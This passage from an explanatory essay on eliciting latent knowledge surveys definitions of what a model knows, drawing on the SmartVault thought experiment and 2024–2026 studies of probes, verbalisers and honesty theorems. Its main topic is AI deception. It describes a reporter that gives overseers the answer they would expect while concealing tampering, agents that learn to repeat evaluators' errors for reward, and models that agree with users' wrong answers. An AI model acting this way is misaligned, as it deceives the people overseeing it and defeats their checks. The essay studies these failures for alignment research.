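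Researchers still disagree about how much such cases count against swaps in general. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion, in which a swap combines a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally dormant. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, so a result isn't spurious just because it uses them. The carry example avoids this dispute because the objection there is that the two directions are unconnected in the model's own computation.

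## When does a model know something it does not say?

Swapping states between inputs can show that a distinction affects a model's output, but not that the model would report the distinction if asked. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a case where a distinction affects the output but goes unreported. A security system called the SmartVault guards a diamond. Its *predictor* uses camera footage and a planned sequence of actions to forecast what the camera will show next. The system searches through many plans and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there.

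The predictor forecasts this misleading footage correctly, so it seems to have inferred that the camera no longer shows the room. People who see only the footage cannot tell. Training a model to report such facts is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

An obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions in words. The reporter has to learn from situations that people understand, because those are the only ones they can label. Two different reporters would fit these labels perfectly. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor's states represent. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the plan. Suppose training covers only cases with a working camera, and the question is whether the diamond is still there.

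| Situation | In training? | Footage shows the diamond? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera works, diamond safe | yes | yes | "yes" | "yes" |
| Camera works, diamond stolen | yes | no | "no" | "no" |
| Camera altered, diamond stolen | no | yes | "no" | "yes" |

Both reporters have the same training loss, so the labels cannot be used to distinguish them. If people make predictable mistakes in labelling, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes. Labelling harder cases reduces the ambiguity but does not remove it as long as some tampering fools every labeller.

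The example assumes that the predictor knows about the tampering. Several definitions would make that assumption precise, but each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

### The state fixes the fact

Aumann's definition is the weakest. It says that a reader of the state knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that would produce that state. If the footage and the plan together determine whether the camera still works, and the predictor's state identifies both, then the predictor knows by this definition whether the camera works.

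Almost everything else meets this definition too. Suppose a prompt contains the product of two 300-digit primes. The state at the last token almost surely identifies the prompt, and the prompt determines the two primes. The model therefore counts as knowing them, although no known method could find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. An untrained transformer would count as knowing them as well. Facts that do not vary with the prompt meet the definition even more easily. The author of *Middlemarch* is the same whatever the prompt, so even a network that maps every prompt to the same state would count as knowing who wrote it.

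### A simple reader can extract the fact

We can rule out the primes by limiting the reader. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, allow only a weighted sum of the numbers in a state. Let h(x, y) be a layer's state at the last token after the model reads question x followed by candidate answer y. By their definition, the model has latent knowledge of the correct answer y* if it normally gives a different answer, but some layer and some list of weights w satisfy

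w·h(x, y*) > w·h(x, y) for every other candidate y.

As written, the definition lets us choose new weights for every question, so it excludes almost nothing. Suppose three candidate answers have the states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The weights (−1, −1) rank the first answer highest, (1, 0) ranks the second highest and (0, 1) the third. In general, suitable weights exist unless the state for the correct answer is a weighted average of the others, which is very unlikely with four candidates and thousands of numbers in each state. A model, even one with random parameters, would therefore have latent knowledge of the correct answer to nearly every question it gets wrong.

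Park and colleagues add a causal check. They look for features that make the correct answer more likely when strengthened, push the model's state along those features, and record the model's new answer. They report that the new answer was correct 84.7% of the time on average over three benchmarks. However, their algorithm uses the correct answer to choose the direction of the push, so the figure does not show that the method can find an answer its user doesn't already know.

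The natural remedy is to hold one set of weights fixed and test it on new questions, as with an ordinary linear probe. The claim that a model knows something can then turn out false. But a probe can still read distinctions that the rest of the network ignores, such as the order of the digits in the small matching network. It can also miss information that the network uses in a nonlinear form, such as an exclusive or.

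### The model could act on the fact

One account from the theory of agents defines knowledge by what an agent could do. Let P be the set of policies available to the agent, where a policy chooses an action for every possible situation e. A fact φ has a value φ(e) in each situation. The agent knows φ if it can always make its policy depend on φ. Formally, if c assigns an available policy to each value of φ, then the combined policy

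e ↦ c(φ(e))(e)

must also be available. For instance, suppose an agent could always sound an alarm and could always stay silent. If it knows whether the camera works, it could also sound the alarm exactly when the camera does not.

For an agent with unlimited computation, this account agrees with Aumann's. An agent that sees only layer A of the running example can press a red button for odd numbers and a green one for even numbers, but it cannot press red exactly when x is at least 4. The two accounts differ when computation is limited. A language model may be able to print "yes" or "no" on request, but it cannot print "yes" exactly when the smaller of two unknown 300-digit primes ends in 3, so on this account it doesn't know the primes.

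The account has some odd consequences. An agent with only one available policy knows everything, because combining that policy with itself gives the same policy again. An agent with two or more actions to choose from cannot know its own action, because it cannot follow the rule "do whatever I am not doing". Extra abilities can also remove knowledge. Suppose an agent has time to work out either the parity of x or whether x is at least 4, but not both. It can do everything an agent limited to parity can do, and more. Yet it can't follow the rule "if x is odd, press red when x is at least 4 and green otherwise; if x is even, press green", so by this account it does not know the parity of x.

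For latent knowledge, the main difficulty is the word "could". A network with fixed weights has only one policy, so it would count as knowing everything. If we allow different instructions, a model that conceals tampering under every instruction has no policy of reporting it, so it may count as ignorant in exactly the case ELK is about. If we allow further training, the model might learn the fact from that training and would then count as having known it all along.

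### One cause behind many answers

Philosophers faced a similar problem with grammar. People follow grammatical rules that they cannot state, so their knowledge must show in something other than their explanations. In 1990 Martin Davies proposed that *tacit knowledge* of a rule requires a particular causal structure inside the system, not just behaviour that matches the rule. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies Davies's account to language models.

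Budding's example is a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". One version of the network has memorised every sentence separately. Another uses a single component for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower and a different one for the Brandenburg Gate. Both versions might give the same answers, but only the version with shared components has tacit knowledge of where the attractions are. An intervention can distinguish them, because changing the Eiffel Tower component changes the answer to every sentence about the tower, while changing one memorised link affects only one sentence.

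Davies set three conditions:

- *Semantic description*: the inputs and outputs have meanings.
- *Causal systematicity*: inputs that follow a common pattern of meaning reach their outputs through a common internal cause.
- *Syntactic structure*: those inputs share an internal property that engages the common cause.

He thought that networks with distributed states could not meet the condition on syntactic structure, because their pattern of activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similar patterns can serve in place of identical ones if they lead to the same later processing.

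Budding cites as evidence 2022 experiments in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts in the language model GPT-J. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model usually gave the new location even when the question was rephrased, and most of its unrelated answers stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over or affected unrelated facts, and Peter Hase and colleagues later found that editing other parts of the model worked about as well as editing the part where the method had located the fact.

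The same experiments show why this definition of knowledge is incomplete. In the edited model, one internal cause produces many sentences that put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, so by this definition the model would have tacit knowledge of something false. Budding deliberately sets aside whether tacit knowledge deserves to be called knowledge.

The account looks for a common cause of the model's outputs, so it also seems to need the model to express what it knows in some form, though not necessarily in answers to questions. In the SmartVault, we could look for one part of the predictor's state that affects its forecasts across many plans that involve tampering. If changing that part turned a forecast of a diamond into a forecast of an empty pedestal, that would be good evidence that the predictor represents the tampering, even if the reporter's answers never mentioned it.

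### Right answers that rank higher inside than outside

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measure a model's knowledge of a fact using a question and a list of plausible answers, some correct and some incorrect. A scoring method S gives each answer a number, and the model's knowledge relative to S is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. *External* scores use only the model's token probabilities, while *internal* scores may use its hidden states. They define a model as having hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score ranks the answers better, on average, than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

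They tested this on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B with about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. Another language model graded the answers. The three external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of generating "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after the question and answer.

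One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows three of the scores for Gemma.

| Answer | Correct? | Chance of generating it | Chance of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
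| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks every pair correctly, but it gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being correct. Perfect knowledge in this sense means ranking every pair correctly, even with low confidence.

The probe beat the best external score for all three models on all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A 40% gap would mean, for example, that the probe ranked 70% of pairs correctly and the external score ranked 50% correctly. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one although the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues also required the model to give that answer a probability below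 1%.

The size of the gap depends on which external scores a study includes. The definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but a study can test only a few. Asking for "True" worked better than the other two external scores in every case, and Llama's gap would have been much larger without it. A better way of asking might close more of the gap. The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on answers marked as correct or incorrect, while the external scores were not.

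Ranking answers is also easier than finding them. Suppose a model can multiply but cannot factor large numbers. If it is given a large number and several pairs of primes, it might compute a state that reveals which pair multiplies to that number. By this measure the model would know the factors perfectly, but only because they were included among the pairs it was given.

The experiment has a milder version of this problem. When the models chose the most likely token at each step, they were right 21.2% of the time on average. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the list whenever it was missing raised it to 32.0%, so most of the improvement depended on already having the answer. Gekhman and colleagues could supply the answer because their facts came from a public database, but nobody could supply one for undetectable tampering.

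### Why correct feedback does not guarantee honesty

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem using *causal influence diagrams*, which draw variables as points and causes as arrows, with separate kinds of points for an agent's decisions and its reward. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees the variable before choosing. A variable is *observable* at a decision if it has such an arrow, and *latent* if it does not.

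Suppose an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The system and its developers both see the reports, but neither sees whether the sun was shining, so sunshine is latent for both. The system may still be better at inferring it. ELK concerns variables that are latent for the people asking, because they cannot make the reward in training depend directly on those variables.

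Friedl and colleagues then distinguish the actual world from the agent's model of it. An answer is *truthful* if it gives the variable's actual value. It is *honest* if it gives the value that is most probable in the agent's model, given what the agent has observed. For example, if a football referee rules a player offside because of a linesman's mistaken report, the ruling is honest but not truthful. The same is true if the referee rejects a correct report because he wrongly believes the linesman took a bribe, even though he had all the information he needed.

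Under certain conditions, the two properties coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information to determine the answer. This suggests rewarding truthful answers in training and hoping the agent will be honest elsewhere. Two theorems describe how this approach can fail.

The first concerns *learnable mistakes*, which occur when the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If evaluators mislabel a random tenth of the cases, the true answer is still the agent's best guess about their verdict. But if they are wrong whenever the footage has a certain kind of glare, an agent that notices the pattern gets more reward by repeating the error. Under the theorem's conditions, every agent that performs optimally in such training is dishonest.

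The other theorem, the impossibility result, allows feedback that is always correct in training. It assumes that the evaluator would make mistakes in at least some situations outside training. The proof compares two goals:

1. One goal rewards the agent for giving the most probable true answer. The other rewards it for matching the evaluator's verdict.
2. In training the evaluator is always right, so the same policies are optimal for both goals.
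3. An agent that pursues the evaluator's approval everywhere therefore performs perfectly in training.
4. In a situation where the evaluator would be wrong, that agent gives the evaluator's answer, while an honest agent gives its own.

The SmartVault table is a small example of this. Its first two rows are the training situations, and the human simulator corresponds to the agent that seeks approval.

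Friedl and colleagues summarise the result as showing that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. The formal theorem is narrower because it assumes that training is *indifferent* between agents that perform optimally, meaning that for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. It follows easily from this assumption that training may produce the dishonest one, but the theorem does not give the probability. Real training methods favour some solutions over others with the same loss. Most attempts might succeed if these methods favoured direct translators strongly enough, but nobody has shown that they do.

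Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so their formal setting also leaves out a difficulty that Christiano and colleagues treat as central. The predictor in the SmartVault might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, whereas a person thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a thief's bag or abroad. An honest reporter would first have to translate one description into the other.

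A method can still improve the odds without guaranteeing success. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training example, then describe an ideal evaluator when they use the model. In one experiment, a small model judged a user's answers to one-digit sums, and the reward often favoured agreeing with wrong answers. The descriptions stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. With these descriptions, the average rate of agreement with wrong answers (the false-positive rate) fell from 47.9% to 21.6%. Of nine runs that differed only in their random seeds, six responded strongly to the descriptions and three kept the model's original habit of agreeing. Since anyone can check a one-digit sum, the experiment does not test whether the method works on facts that are latent for people.

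### What access to internal states could add

The impossibility proof works because the honest agent and the approval-seeking agent behave identically in training. Their internal computations might still differ, but Friedl and colleagues leave feedback from interpretability tools to future work.

In principle, we could distinguish the two reporters even on training examples by changing the part of the predictor's state that records tampering while keeping the plan and the predicted footage fixed. A direct translator's answer should change, but a human simulator's should not, because the simulator's answer depends only on what a person would see. However, we would first have to find the part that records tampering, which is much of the original problem. As in the previous section's cases, a flexible map could also create the link it appears to discover.

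Reading internal states is not enough. The reporter in the SmartVault already reads the predictor's states, as does any probe. Suppose one direction in those states tracks whether the diamond is there, and another tracks whether the footage shows it. The two agree on every example that people can label correctly, so a probe trained on those labels could learn either direction or a mixture of both. To avoid the problem the theorem describes, a method needs some other basis for choosing the right direction, such as evidence about how the predictor uses it.

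### Asking a second model to describe the states

Some tools replace the probe with a second language model, the *verbaliser*. They insert a target model's internal states into the verbaliser, which then answers questions about them in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the answers contain anything that the target's input does not already reveal.

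They examined two methods. Patchscopes inserts the state of a single token into a model that has had no special training. LIT trains the verbaliser to answer questions from a whole layer's states. The questions were about simple facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, the same language model answered from the target's input text alone.

| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
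|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Input text only | 64% | 68% |

On these questions, access to the internal states gave no advantage on average. The states could have served only as a copy of the text. To check this, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input from a layer's states, then had a language model answer from the reconstruction. This method did about as well as LIT on most kinds of question.

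A better test needs facts that the target knows and the verbaliser does not. In one such test, researchers trained target models on biographies of invented people, each with a home country, a favourite food and other attributes. In one version, the attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by each person's name. A second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used made-up names and attributes. The table gives the accuracy for each person's country when both the target and the verbaliser were versions of Llama.

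| Invented people | Input text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Attributes shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Everything made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT's 72% does not establish that the verbaliser can read out what the target model has learned. When the verbaliser was given states from a target trained on shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned. It seems to have recovered the name from the states and guessed the attributes from that. In this respect it resembles a human simulator, which outputs what someone else would conclude from the input.

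The reverse test gave a similar result. Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser on invented people that the target had never encountered. Depending on the attribute, LIT still gave the correct answer 12% to 45% of the time and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbaliser would score zero. That is too strict, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and a verbaliser that had learned them would sometimes guess correctly. Patchscopes also gets one attempt per layer, and any correct attempt counts. The higher scores are harder to explain by guessing, at least for LIT, which gets only one attempt.

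Some of the failures may be due to the states and not the verbaliser. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the made-up attributes directly from the target's states, and the probe was right only 18% to 38% of the time. The target had learned the facts, but the states examined may not have held them in an accessible form.

These results cover two methods and models of about 8 billion parameters, so they do not settle how well newer or larger verbalisers work. But they show that a description is evidence of latent knowledge only if it is better than what the verbaliser could produce from the input and its own knowledge.

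Researchers have already tried using such tools to identify harmful knowledge in models. Li and colleagues still consider the approach promising but call for controlled tests of what the descriptions convey.
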